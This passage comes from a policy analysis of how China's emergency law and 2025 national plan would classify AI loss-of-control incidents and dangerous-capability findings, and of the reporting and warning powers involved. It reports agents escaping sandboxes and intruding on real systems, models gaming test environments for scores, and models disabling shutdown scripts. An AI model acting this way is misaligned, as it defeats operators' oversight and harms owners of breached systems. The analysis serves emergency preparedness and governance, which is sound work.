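# How an AI loss-of-control event would be classified under China's four emergency categories

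## The four categories and the AI events to be sorted

Chinese law sorts emergencies into four categories: natural disasters, accidents and disasters, public health events, and social security incidents. The ministry in charge, the reporting duties and the legal powers differ between categories. Neither the statute on emergencies nor the national plan that accompanies it places AI failures in any of the four. If an AI system in China escaped its operators' control, or if testers found that a new model could help someone build a weapon, officials would have to decide whether the event was legally an emergency and, if so, which kind.

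### The statute and the plan

The statute is the Emergency Response Law (*中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024). The National People's Congress Standing Committee, which legislates between the annual sessions of China's parliament, first passed it in 2007 and revised it on 28 June 2024, with effect from 1 November that year. *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2024) compares the final text with the drafts of 2021 and 2023, both titled Emergency Response and Management Law, a name that may still appear in older commentary. The law covers four phases of an emergency: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

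In Article 2, the National People's Congress Standing Committee defined an emergency (突发事件, literally a "sudden event") as a natural disaster, an accident or disaster, a public health event or a social security incident that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious social harm, and needs emergency measures in response. The harm need not have happened yet. The list has no catch-all category, so a new type of event must fit one of the four or fall outside the definition.

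Article 26 directs the State Council, China's cabinet, to draw up a national overall plan for emergencies. Special plans for particular types of emergency and plans by individual ministries supply the detail. The Party Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the current overall plan in February 2025 and repealed the 2005 decision that had put its predecessor into force. Xinhua, the state news agency, carried the main text in a dispatch of 25 February, *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*. The plan governs the central leadership's own handling of "particularly major" emergencies, the highest of four levels, and serves as guidance for the rest of the country. It defines an emergency in the same words as Article 2, but adds examples for each category and names the bodies that lead the response.

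### Examples and lead bodies

The table below pairs the plan's examples with the lead bodies, the ministries or offices that coordinate the national response to a type of emergency. Accidents and disasters take up several rows because the plan assigns them to more than one lead body.

| Category | Events listed in the plan | Lead body named in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters (自然灾害) | Floods and droughts; severe weather; earthquakes; geological, marine and biological disasters; forest and grassland fires | Ministry of Emergency Management (MEM) |
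| Accidents and disasters (事故灾难): work safety | Work-safety accidents in industry, mining, commerce and other businesses | MEM |
| Accidents and disasters: environment | Ecological and environmental incidents | Ministry of Ecology and Environment |
| Accidents and disasters: networks and data | Cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) |
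| Accidents and disasters: others | Transport accidents; marine oil spills; accidents with public facilities and equipment; nuclear accidents; fires | No separate body named for these |
| Public health events (公共卫生事件) | Epidemics; group illness of unknown cause; mass poisoning; food and drug safety incidents; animal epidemics; other events that gravely affect public life and health | National Health Commission |
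| Social security incidents (社会安全事件) | Criminal cases; terrorism; mass incidents; ethnic and religious incidents; financial, foreign-related and other emergencies that affect market or social stability | Ministry of Public Security (MPS), for major incidents |

These examples are not exhaustive. The plan introduces each list with "mainly includes", and the lists for public health and social security end with a catch-all. The plan has no fifth category, but the existing four can cover events that the drafters did not name. AI security appears in the plan only among the things that authorities should monitor.

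The categories also group events by different criteria. Natural disasters share a type of cause, while public health events share a type of harm. Accidents and disasters share mostly a setting, such as mines, roads, reactors or computer networks. Social security incidents tend to involve crime or conflict between people, though a financial emergency may involve neither. An event can therefore fit two categories at once, and the plan itself states that emergencies often overlap or set off further ones.

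For accidents and disasters, the lead body depends on the type of event. A factory explosion goes to MEM, a chemical spill into a river to the environment ministry, and a serious network intrusion to the CAC, the country's internet regulator. (The plan uses the regulator's Party name, 中央网信办, but in practice it is the same office.) The national lead body coordinates within its field, with its duties set out in the special plans, but local authorities normally command the response on the ground. In a major or particularly major emergency, the provincial Party committee and government are in principle in command, and national bodies take over where necessary.

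### One word for safety and security

English translations of these texts can be misleading, because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. Translators choose between the two mostly by convention. For example, 安全生产 becomes "work safety", 网络安全 becomes "cybersecurity" and 社会安全事件 becomes "social security incident".

The word 安全 has no standard English translation in AI documents. The cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses "safety" in the title and "cybersecurity" in the English name of TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. Wang (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, reproduced an industry pledge whose English title translates the word as "Security and Safety". *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, uses "safe/secure". 安全 also appears in the Chinese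 names for factory accidents, hacking and terrorism, so the phrase 人工智能安全 in an official document is weak evidence about classification.

"Social security" here is closest to the English idea of public order. Chinese uses a different term, 社会保障, for pensions and welfare payments. Chinascope's English summary of the plan, *The CCP Published “National Emergency Response Plan for Sudden Incidents”*, lists criminal cases, terrorism, ethnic and religious conflicts, financial crises, foreign-related incidents and "mass incidents", which it explains as large-scale protests or unrest. The financial and foreign-related items fit the idea of public order less well than the others.

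### Two kinds of AI event

A dangerous-capability discovery is a finding, usually in testing, that a model can do something that could cause severe harm, before any harm has occurred. Developers and outside evaluators test models on tasks in areas such as hacking or biology and compare the results with a threshold fixed in advance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes one such Chinese scheme, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The scheme has "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. A model that makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents would cross a red line, and the developer might then have to restrict further development or hold back the release.

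The same paper contains a clear example of a finding. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, reported on fifteen code-generating models from the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two of them high risk. One concern was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model. The testers could learn this without anyone being attacked. Findings can also come from groups other than developers and state institutes. In August 2026 Concordia AI announced in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold" on its own risk monitor.

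The other event is a runaway agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a command line or login credentials. Here, an agent is runaway when it acts on real computers or accounts beyond what its operators authorised. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Hugging Face then analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the forensic work.

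TC260 describes the same pattern without naming a company. Citing industry reports, the committee describes models that exploited flaws in an isolated test environment to improve their scores, then broke out and intruded on real systems. It also mentions models that were told to shut down but altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working on the task.

A single episode can involve both kinds of event. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) of Britain's AI Security Institute, as The Straits Times also reported. Testers learn what the model can do from such an episode because the model has just done it. Whether the model also counts as a runaway agent depends on what it reached outside the sandbox.

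### What "loss of control" means in Chinese usage

From here on, "loss-of-control event" means an event in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot promptly correct or stop it. This covers most worrying cases of a runaway agent, but not an agent that oversteps its permissions and stops when first told to.

Chinese usage is less definite. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established definition of AI loss of control (失控) in Chinese literature. But two months earlier, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had reported growing concern about the subject in a new Chinese standards roadmap.

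Li Qiang, who wrote the glossary and heads a military law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, started from the ordinary meaning of "control" and from a scenario in the 2025 edition of TC260's framework. In that scenario, an AI system makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. Li's own definition is much broader, and counts an AI system as out of control if it does not run according to the goals humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

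Taken literally, the first half of that would cover an ordinary software fault that an engineer quickly fixes. Li also puts two different risks under the heading: an agent may depart from its set behaviour, with unpredictable physical consequences, or extremists and terrorists may use a model to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, so that existing controls on those weapons fail. In the weapons case, the model may be doing exactly what its user asks. Capability tests are meant to find that danger early, and it belongs more with dangerous-capability discoveries than with runaway agents.

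He also suggests that lawyers could borrow international law's tests for when a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means that the state organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions, as well as funding, training or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular acts. Applied to AI, the stricter test would require human command over each action, and many agents in ordinary use would fail it because they are designed to work without step-by-step orders. The glossary is academic work and does not bind any ministry.

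Other countries have the same difficulty. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "loss of control" for failures of human oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. In November 2025, Apollo Research's *Global Policy* page also described policymakers as working without a uniform definition. Neither the Emergency Response Law nor the overall plan assigns "loss of control" to a category, so a Chinese official would have to classify a runaway agent by what it did and what harm it caused or threatened.

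### What depends on the category

"Management by category" (分类管理) is one of the working principles that the National People's Congress Standing Committee wrote into Article 16. In the law and the plan that Xinhua published, the category affects five things:

- The lead body. A social security incident points to the MPS and a public health event to the National Health Commission. An accident or disaster may point to MEM, the environment ministry or the CAC, depending on its type.
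- Grading. Article 3 sets four levels (ordinary, relatively large, major and particularly major) according to social harm and reach, for every category except social security incidents. The plan leaves the grading of those to separate rules. Under the plan, counties in principle command the response to ordinary emergencies, cities to relatively large ones, and provinces to the two levels above.
- Reporting and warning. A company that has an accident must bring the source of danger under control and report to the county government at once. If its own problems or staff give rise to a social security incident, it must report under the applicable rules and send a responsible person to the scene to calm those involved. The colour-coded public warnings, from blue up to red, do not extend to social security incidents. Article 69 instead requires local authorities to report such incidents up the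 hierarchy, including those about to happen.
- Emergency powers. Article 73 contains eleven groups of measures for natural disasters, accidents and disasters, and public health events. Article 74 has a separate and shorter list of five for social security incidents.
- The inquiry. Articles 87 and 92 oblige the government in charge to assess the losses and establish the course and cause of an emergency, whatever its category. After a particularly major one, the State Council sends an investigation team, or the central leadership authorises a department to lead, and the findings become a basis for compensation and for holding people responsible. The department that led the response would be an obvious candidate for that authorisation, though the plan does not require the choice.

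## What Chinese official documents say about where AI belongs

The 2025 national plan mentions AI security once, in a list of risks that authorities should monitor. AI does not appear in the plan's list of emergency categories or its list of lead bodies. The closest entry in the category list is cybersecurity incidents, which appears to be new. Later plans and AI documents call for emergency response to AI risks, but their published summaries do not assign those risks to a category.

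### How cybersecurity became an accident

The predecessor of the 2025 plan dates from 2005, and the government made it public on 8 January 2006. China Daily's *Emergency response guidelines announced* (2006) noted that the release followed a run of contaminated drinking water, bird flu outbreaks and mine accidents. Two weeks later, the State Council issued arrangements for nine kinds of accident. Xinhua's *Contigency plan issued for accidental calamities* (2006) listed them as production safety, railways, civil aviation, maritime rescue, subways, large power failures, nuclear accidents, the environment and "communication security". Cybersecurity was not on the list, since "communication security" probably meant keeping telecommunications running rather than preventing hacking.

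Huainan, a city in the eastern province of Anhui, later explicitly separated communications outages from cybersecurity incidents. Its overall emergency plan of 31 December 2020 classifies a communications outage as an accident, and the city's industry and information technology bureau leads the response. The plan classifies a cybersecurity incident as a social security incident, in the same group as terrorism and serious crime.

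Even so, Huainan's cyberspace office, not the police, leads on cybersecurity, just as the local branch of the central bank leads on financial emergencies. The 2025 national plan also assigns cybersecurity to the cyberspace authorities, so the new category would not change the lead body in a city like Huainan. The move would affect public warnings, because neither Huainan nor the national plan uses the colour-coded scale for social security incidents.

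Huainan is only one city, but its approach may have been common in Anhui, because its 2020 plan was based on the provincial plan and says lower plans must not contradict higher ones. It also says plans must be revised promptly when a higher plan changes, so Huainan should by now have moved cybersecurity incidents to the accidents and disasters category. The 2020 plan does not mention AI, even among the things to monitor. It is unclear how many provinces and cities have rewritten their plans since February 2025, and whether any of them now names AI incidents.

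The 2025 plan was probably the first national plan to count cybersecurity incidents as accidents, since they were not among the nine kinds of accident listed in 2006 and Huainan still put them in another category in 2020. A network intrusion is usually a crime, and Huainan classified it accordingly. The 2025 plan groups intrusions with mine collapses and reactor accidents instead, so criminal involvement does not by itself take an event out of the accident category. A runaway AI agent that breaks into a company's servers resembles an event already on the accident list, whether or not anyone told it to break in.

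### AI security in the monitoring list

The plan's only reference to AI is in section 3.2.1, on monitoring. In the text Xinhua published, local authorities and ministries are to improve their monitoring of more than twenty things. The list starts with weather, hydrology and earthquakes, and ends with financial anomalies, network data security and AI security. The stated purpose is to detect early signs of trouble that could lead to an emergency, and to propose warnings and countermeasures.

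Many items on the monitoring list are not emergencies, such as the distribution and movement of people, the state of transport, critical infrastructure and objects in space. The items that do correspond to emergencies span all four categories: earthquakes are natural disasters, infectious diseases are public health events, financial anomalies can precede a social security incident, and network data security belongs with accidents. AI's inclusion therefore means that officials should monitor it, but does not settle what kind of emergency an AI failure would be. Like AI, objects in space are monitored but have no entry in the category list.

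Neither Section 1.3, which defines the categories, nor Section 2.1, which names the lead bodies, contains the term for artificial intelligence (人工智能). Xinhua introduced its text as the plan's "main contents", so the full document might conceivably contain more. But a rule assigning AI to a category or lead body would normally appear in one of these two sections, and Xinhua's text includes both.

Some English accounts overstate what the monitoring list shows. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 conference paper on frontier safety policies, write that China "classifies AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters". They base this on the list in section 3.2.1, which they describe as covering areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". This claim is wrong if it refers to the four legal categories, and defensible only in the looser sense that AI and earthquakes are on the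 same list.

Two smaller details in their account are also inaccurate. The plan lists "AI security" as a field to monitor, without the word for "incident" (事件) that it uses in the category list. "Mass monitoring and prevention" (群测群防) refers to the involvement of ordinary people, which the plan calls for combining with monitoring by professionals.

Zhang and colleagues also infer from the list that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The list is weak support for that, because it also includes plant pests and food safety, where most problems are far from catastrophic. They use "emergency" to mean a near-catastrophe with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The legal term also covers much smaller events, including ones a county government can handle.

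Two other official statements better support the paper's broader argument that the leadership wants to prepare for AI emergencies. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. The State Council later promised "rapid, effective response" for emerging technologies such as AI in a white paper on national security. Neither statement, as the paper quotes it, assigns AI emergencies to a category.

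*Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an Open Forum article by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian charity Good Ancestors, makes a similar claim. They write that the Chinese plan listed AI security, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, "as a potential national disaster", and that no other country has a national plan for an AI crisis. The monitoring list is not a list of disasters, and it names network data security rather than cyberattacks. The plan covers emergencies of every kind, so an AI emergency could come under it, but the published text has no response procedure specific to AI.

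Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) more accurately described the passage as a section on risks that require monitoring. It presented the reference to AI as a sign that the authorities were bringing AI into emergency planning, which is a reasonable and more modest inference.

### Whether the cybersecurity entry covers AI

The plan does not name AI events. The drafters may have thought that these events already fall under "cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents" and did not need to be named. Or they may have known that AI could cause emergencies and left the category open.

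Institutional practice favours the first reading. The CAC claimed a role in AI emergencies before the plan appeared. In August 2024 its director, Zhuang Rongwen, said that China would develop standards for AI safety testing and emergency response, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. TC260, a cybersecurity committee, writes the main AI safety frameworks, and its incident guide for generative AI takes its incident types from a national cybersecurity standard. The legislature also put a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it.

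All this shows which officials are likely to respond first, but it is less informative about what the plan's wording means. The monitoring list counts against the first reading because it puts network data security and AI security next to each other as separate items. The drafters would have had little reason to add AI security if they had thought of AI as part of network security.

The Politburo also listed AI and cybersecurity separately three days after the plan's release. At a study session on 28 February 2025, it placed AI risks under "public security", along with disaster prevention, production safety, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity, Concordia AI reported. "Public security" here is much broader than the "social security incident" of emergency law. It includes natural disasters, factory accidents and contaminated food, so listing AI under it does not establish which of the four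 categories AI belongs to.

However, items listed separately can overlap. The category list itself has separate entries for cybersecurity, network data security and information security, which overlap considerably. The separate mention of AI is therefore only moderate evidence that the drafters saw it as a field of its own.

The accident list ends with the character 等, "and others". In Chinese drafting 等 can also close a complete list, but this one opens with "mainly includes", so the open-ended reading is the natural one. An official could therefore treat an AI failure as an accident without first calling it a cybersecurity incident. But the other three lists are open-ended too. The public health catch-all covers events that gravely affect life and health, and the social security catch-all covers events that affect market or social stability. The accident list has no such test, so an official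 would have to argue that an event resembles the listed examples. That would be easy for a runaway agent that damages computer systems, but much harder for a laboratory finding that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

The same character appears in the list of lead bodies, with a different effect. MEM coordinates work-safety, natural-disaster "and other" emergencies, while the CAC's entry covers only its three named fields. Read literally, an AI accident outside those fields would fall to MEM more easily than to the CAC. One character is weak evidence for that reading, especially since the plan leaves exact duties to the special plans. Still, the wording gives the CAC no general responsibility for AI emergencies.

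In Open Forum, Grundy and Sadler make a more substantive objection to treating AI events as cyber incidents, though they are writing about Australia. The Australian crisis framework defines a cyber incident by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. They argue that a model coaching someone through making a biological weapon affects none of the three. They say the same of a model that evades its operators and copies itself, because the harm comes from autonomous behaviour and not from a compromised system. The first example is convincing, but the second depends on where the copies go, since a model that copies itself onto other people's servers without permission has compromised those servers.

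The first reading therefore applies to runaway agents that harm networks or data, and the second applies to most other AI events. For the rest, the plan allows the Party Central Committee and the State Council to approve a new national command if no existing one fits. A national special plan for AI emergencies could also name the category and the lead body in advance. The department drafting it would have to consult MEM before submitting it for approval.

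### Documents since February 2025

TC260's governance frameworks classify risks rather than events. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, grades AI risk by a system's intelligence, the nature of its application and the scale of its use, as Sheehan and Singer explain. A system can therefore have a high grade before anything has gone wrong, whereas emergency grading ranks an event by its harm and reach. The framework also proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, but these are technical measures for developers and operators, and the framework is non-binding.

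Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance and that contributors included the CAC's own data and technology centre. Its risk chapter has three headings: risks inherent in AI, risks in its application, and secondary risks. None corresponds to an emergency category. The Chinese word for "secondary" here, 衍生, may cause confusion because the national plan also uses it for emergencies that grow out of earlier ones.

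In the preface, TC260 warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that risks in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world. It also sees signs that AI systems are beginning to improve themselves, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology will advance beyond what humans can foresee and control. Although TC260 is a cybersecurity committee, its warning about physical harm fits poorly with a purely cyber classification.

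State media coverage of version 3.0 presents emergency handling mainly as a company's job. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by China's national radio broadcaster, CNR, companies should improve their internal management and emergency procedures so that they can find, locate and deal with problems, while government departments concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and assessment. The CNR report does not mention the four emergency categories.

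The two national plans of 2026 add little about where AI belongs. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March, sets policy for 2026 to 2030. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) examined all thirty references to AI in the plan and found a call for safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response across the life of an AI system. The only specific risks it found were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. It reported no assignment of AI to an emergency category.

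At the same political meetings, Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed an AI emergency mechanism involving several departments and regular drills. He sits on the standing committee of China's national political advisory body, so the proposal carries some prestige but no legal force. It suggests that at least one experienced official thinks the existing arrangements are insufficient.

The State Council's plan for the emergency system, released in June 2026, would have been a natural place to assign AI a category, but its scope is narrower than its title suggests. Xinhua's summary, *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026), describes five core tasks and seventeen key projects in workplace safety and in disaster prevention, mitigation and relief. It does not mention AI. This is weak evidence that the emergency authorities were not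 treating AI as a work safety priority, because a summary of this length leaves out most of a plan.

The CAC has been more specific about the dangers. In May 2026 it issued a policy with the economic planning agency and the industry ministry that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents, Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reported. Developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems outside. According to a Concordia AI newsletter headline on 10 September, the regulator flagged biological risks from AI as well as loss of control.

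The biological item matters for classification because it shows that the CAC is interested in a danger that does not fit easily under cybersecurity, network data security or information security. But a regulator can warn about a risk without leading the response to it, and the reported warnings do not assign these dangers to an emergency category.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a separate list of six AI risks in the same month. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* lists them as threats to political security, stronger cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, technological monopoly, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. Loss of control is not among the six. Chen called for better monitoring and early warning, in language close to the national plan's. The plan does not name his ministry as one of the lead bodies.

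A statute could settle which category AI accidents belong to, but none is close to adoption. In March 2026 the National People's Congress Standing Committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, and Concordia AI expected further AI provisions to be added to existing laws piece by piece. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October discussed AI laws drafted by experts, but even if one of those drafts assigned AI accidents to a category, officials could not rely on it until the legislature adopted it.

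## Deciding whether there is an emergency at all

An AI agent running out of control on other people's computers can be an emergency under Chinese law before it has done any damage. A dangerous capability that testers find in a laboratory is probably a hazard instead, like a crack in a dam, although the wording of the law leaves some room to call it an emergency. Companies and officials must report and assess hazards, and a serious hazard can justify a public warning, but the main emergency powers start only once an event has occurred.

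### The three tests

To be an emergency, an event must happen suddenly, cause or be able to cause serious social harm, and need emergency measures. It must also fit one of the four categories. The Emergency Response Law defines none of these terms. It mentions AI only once, in Article 56, as a technology that can help officials manage emergencies. Wei's comparison shows the same definition in the 2021 and 2023 drafts and the final text, so the drafting history doesn't clarify it.

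The table shows how the tests apply to three situations. The answers are inferences from the wording, because neither the law nor the national plan applies the definition to AI.

| Test | Capability found in testing | Escape contained inside a laboratory | Agent active on outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens suddenly | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Causes or may cause serious social harm | Possibly, but only after further steps | Only while the outcome is uncertain | Depends on what the agent reaches and does |
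| Needs emergency measures | Usually not, if the developer can withhold the model | Not once staff have stopped the agent | Yes, if the operator cannot stop it promptly |
| Emergency? | Probably not | Probably not, after containment | Yes, if the harm could be serious |

"Sudden" cannot simply mean fast, because the national plan lists droughts and epidemics as emergencies, and both can build up over months. A loss-of-control event could therefore still count as sudden even if the model took weeks to train. The bigger obstacle is that Article 2 covers things that "happen" (发生). An agent breaking out of a test environment clearly fits that wording, but when testers find that a model can write attack code, the only thing that has happened is that they learned about this ability.

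The second test sets no minimum probability. An agent on outside systems that opens an unauthorised email account is unlikely to threaten serious social harm, but one that spreads through a hospital network could do so within minutes. An escape that stays inside a laboratory is harder to assess while it is happening. Suppose an agent gets from its test machine into the company's internal network and engineers cut it off ten minutes later. Until they have checked the logs, they may not know whether it copied itself elsewhere, and officials could reasonably regard serious harm as possible. If the logs show that it did not spread, officials would no longer have that reason for expecting possible harm.

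A company's first assurance that an escaped AI stayed inside the company's systems deserves some caution. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that soon after the Hugging Face break-in, developers identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

The third test excludes dangers that ordinary management can handle. Article 10 supports this test by requiring emergency measures to be proportionate to the possible harm and officials to prefer the option that interferes least with people's rights. A developer that finds a dangerous capability before release can often deal with it by keeping the model private. Sentinel, a forecasting group, reported that a Chinese open-source company was delaying the release of a model's weights (the files that make up a trained model) because of cyber risks. If the delay works,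 the state doesn't need to step in. Ordinary management may not be enough for an agent running on stolen accounts, because its operator may have no way to switch it off.

The law can apply even if the agent is outside China. Under Article 104, when an emergency abroad harms or may harm Chinese people, companies or property, the foreign ministry handles it with other departments and the local governments concerned. This could cover an agent that escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese companies, although the article provides no way to stop the agent at its source.

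### Whether a dangerous capability is an event or a hazard

The argument for treating a finding as an emergency starts from the words "may cause", with which the legislature chose to include possible harm. Some capabilities could cause very great harm. Articles 1 and 5 also make prevention one of the law's purposes, so it would be odd if officials had to wait for an attack. The argument is strongest for models whose weights are already public, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

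According to Matias and Zhang, researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. No single company could remove that danger by reversing a decision about a release.

The opposing argument is that "may" in Article 2 applies to the harm, not the event. If a chemical tanker overturns beside a reservoir without leaking, an event has occurred that may still cause harm. A tanker sitting in a depot with a faulty valve is also dangerous, but no event has occurred. On this view, a finding about a model is like the faulty valve.

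Other articles of the Emergency Response Law support this reading because they distinguish emergencies from dangers that have not yet produced one. Article 33 deals with "hazard sources" (危险源), and Article 35 requires every organisation to remove "hidden dangers" (隐患) promptly. Article 60 distinguishes between discovering an emergency and discovering an abnormal situation in which one may occur. Article 96 penalises organisations that find a hidden danger and fail to remove it in time, if an emergency results.

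The broad reading would also cover far too much. Dams, chemical plants and reactors can all cause serious harm, and inspectors regularly find faults in them. If the possibility of harm were enough, much of Chinese industry would be in a permanent state of emergency. A supporter of the broad reading could reply that only sudden and severe findings should count, but then whether there is an emergency would depend on how suddenly the danger was discovered, and the law does not treat discovery as the event.

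The hazard reading is therefore the better one. The strongest objection is that officials would have to wait for an attack before acting, but the law and the plan both weaken this objection by allowing earlier action. However, a finding can coincide with a sudden event that may cause serious harm. For example, thieves might steal the weights of a model that testers have just found to be dangerous, or testers might find a dangerous capability because criminals have begun to use it.

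Deliberate publication of the weights is a borderline case. It resembles an event because it happens on a particular day and nobody can fully reverse it. But developers publish models routinely and lawfully, and the harm depends on what other people do with them. Neither the law nor the plan resolves whether publication counts as an event.

The Toronto demonstration shows the drawback of the hazard reading. If the researchers had been in China, their result would not have been an emergency. A real worm of the same kind would probably have become one as soon as it started to spread, but by then it would be much harder to stop.

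### What the authorities can do before harm occurs

The mildest step is monitoring, and the discovery of a dangerous capability is clearly the kind of early sign (苗头性信息) that authorities are supposed to look for under the plan. Article 62 then requires local governments at county level and above to pool what they know about hidden dangers, consult specialists where necessary, and assess how likely an emergency is and what effects it might have.

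Article 33 goes further by requiring county governments to register and inspect hazards that could easily lead to natural disasters, accidents or public health events, and to order the organisations responsible to take precautions. Provinces and larger cities must do the same for hazards that could easily lead to major or particularly major emergencies. If a local government treated a model as a hazard, it could order the developer to take precautions without first declaring an emergency.

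Whether a model can be a hazard source is uncertain. The article does not limit the term to physical objects, but it pairs "hazard sources" with "hazard areas" and makes the local government where they are located responsible for both. That suits a chemical plant better than a model with copies in several data centres. The authorities must also publish basic information about registered hazards, subject to state rules, and doing so for an AI model might help attackers locate it.

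Under Article 64, local authorities must issue a public warning when a foreseeable emergency is about to happen or has become more likely. A finding that a widely used model can produce working attack code arguably shows that a serious cyberattack has become more likely, so it could justify a warning even though it is not itself an emergency. The expected emergency would have to be an accident, natural disaster or public health event, because the warning system excludes social security incidents.

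A blue or yellow warning lets officials activate emergency plans, step up monitoring and advise the public. An orange or red warning also lets them put response teams on standby, guard critical infrastructure and close or restrict vulnerable places. The plan also allows authorities to suspend business and production where necessary, within the law. Much of this suits a typhoon better than an AI model, as does the requirement that an alert state the area likely to be affected. Guarding power and communications networks would still be useful against a runaway agent. Neither the law nor the plan sets out what would make an AI warning yellow rather than red, so the State Council or a department it chooses would have to write that standard.

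The next step is a full emergency response. The text Xinhua published directs authorities to start one immediately if an event has happened or they judge that one is about to happen. Article 72 of the law is narrower and requires a response "after an emergency occurs".

The difference matters most when officials want to compel a company to do something. The plan can call for officials to mobilise early, but the special powers in Articles 73 and 74 begin after the event. An official who wanted to act sooner would probably have a stronger legal basis under the hazard powers in Article 33 or the warning powers in Article 67. This conclusion comes from reading the two texts together, and neither states it.

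Two other provisions of the plan seem well suited to frontier AI, but both apply only once an event has begun. One requires immediate reporting of an event that could develop into a major or particularly major emergency, even if its current grade is low. The other directs authorities to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are improbable, high-risk and unusual.

In the first hours of an escape, an agent that has reached two outside servers has done little harm and would rank low on damage alone. If it is copying itself and nobody knows how to stop it, officials should still report it upwards immediately, and they can respond at a higher level than the damage would justify. When there is only a laboratory finding and no event has occurred, Article 62 is the better basis for reporting, because it requires local governments to report upwards as soon as they think a major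 emergency may occur.

### Who has to report a danger

A developer does not need to decide whether its finding is legally an emergency before reporting it. Article 35 requires all organisations to report possible emergencies within their own operations, along with the precautions they have taken. Wei's comparison shows that the 2021 draft imposed this duty on "legal persons and other organisations" and that later texts changed this to "all units", but both wordings cover an AI company.

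Article 60 extends the reporting duty to any person or organisation that discovers an abnormal situation in which an emergency may occur. They must report it immediately to the local government, the responsible department or a designated specialist body. This would cover an independent testing group, as well as an engineer who notices that an agent has started using unfamiliar credentials. If the report reaches the wrong office, that office must pass it on at once, so a developer that cannot tell whether its problem belongs to the CAC or MEM can report to either.

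The word "abnormal" is difficult to apply. An agent that ignores a shutdown command is plainly abnormal, but a high score on a biology test may be what the developer expected from a larger model. The law does not specify when an expected but dangerous capability becomes reportable. It also sets no deadline in hours for these general duties, unlike the rules on cybersecurity incidents.

The penalties for failing to act on a danger apply mainly after something goes wrong. Under Article 96, a company that fails to remove a known hidden danger can be ordered to suspend business and fined 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to one million yuan in especially serious cases, but only if an emergency of at least the "relatively large" grade follows, the second-lowest of the four. A developer that did not act on an alarming test result would therefore escape the fine if no such emergency followed. Officials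 who fail to issue a timely warning are liable to disciplinary action under Article 95 only if damage results, though their superiors can order them to correct the failure in any case.

### The 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities

The closest existing model for reporting a danger before it causes harm is in cybersecurity. The Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which the industry ministry, the CAC and the MPS issued in July 2021, cover both hardware and software. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product, even one that nobody has exploited, must verify it immediately and assess how much harm it could do. The company must then report the vulnerability to the industry ministry's information-sharing platform within two days and fix it promptly.

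The rules are therefore more precise than the Emergency Response Law about the reporter, the recipient and the deadline:

| Who reports | What triggers the duty | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any organisation (Article 35) | A possible emergency in its own operations | Local government or relevant department | Promptly, under the applicable rules |
| Any person or organisation (Article 60) | An emergency, or abnormal signs that one may occur | Local government, responsible department or designated body | Immediately |
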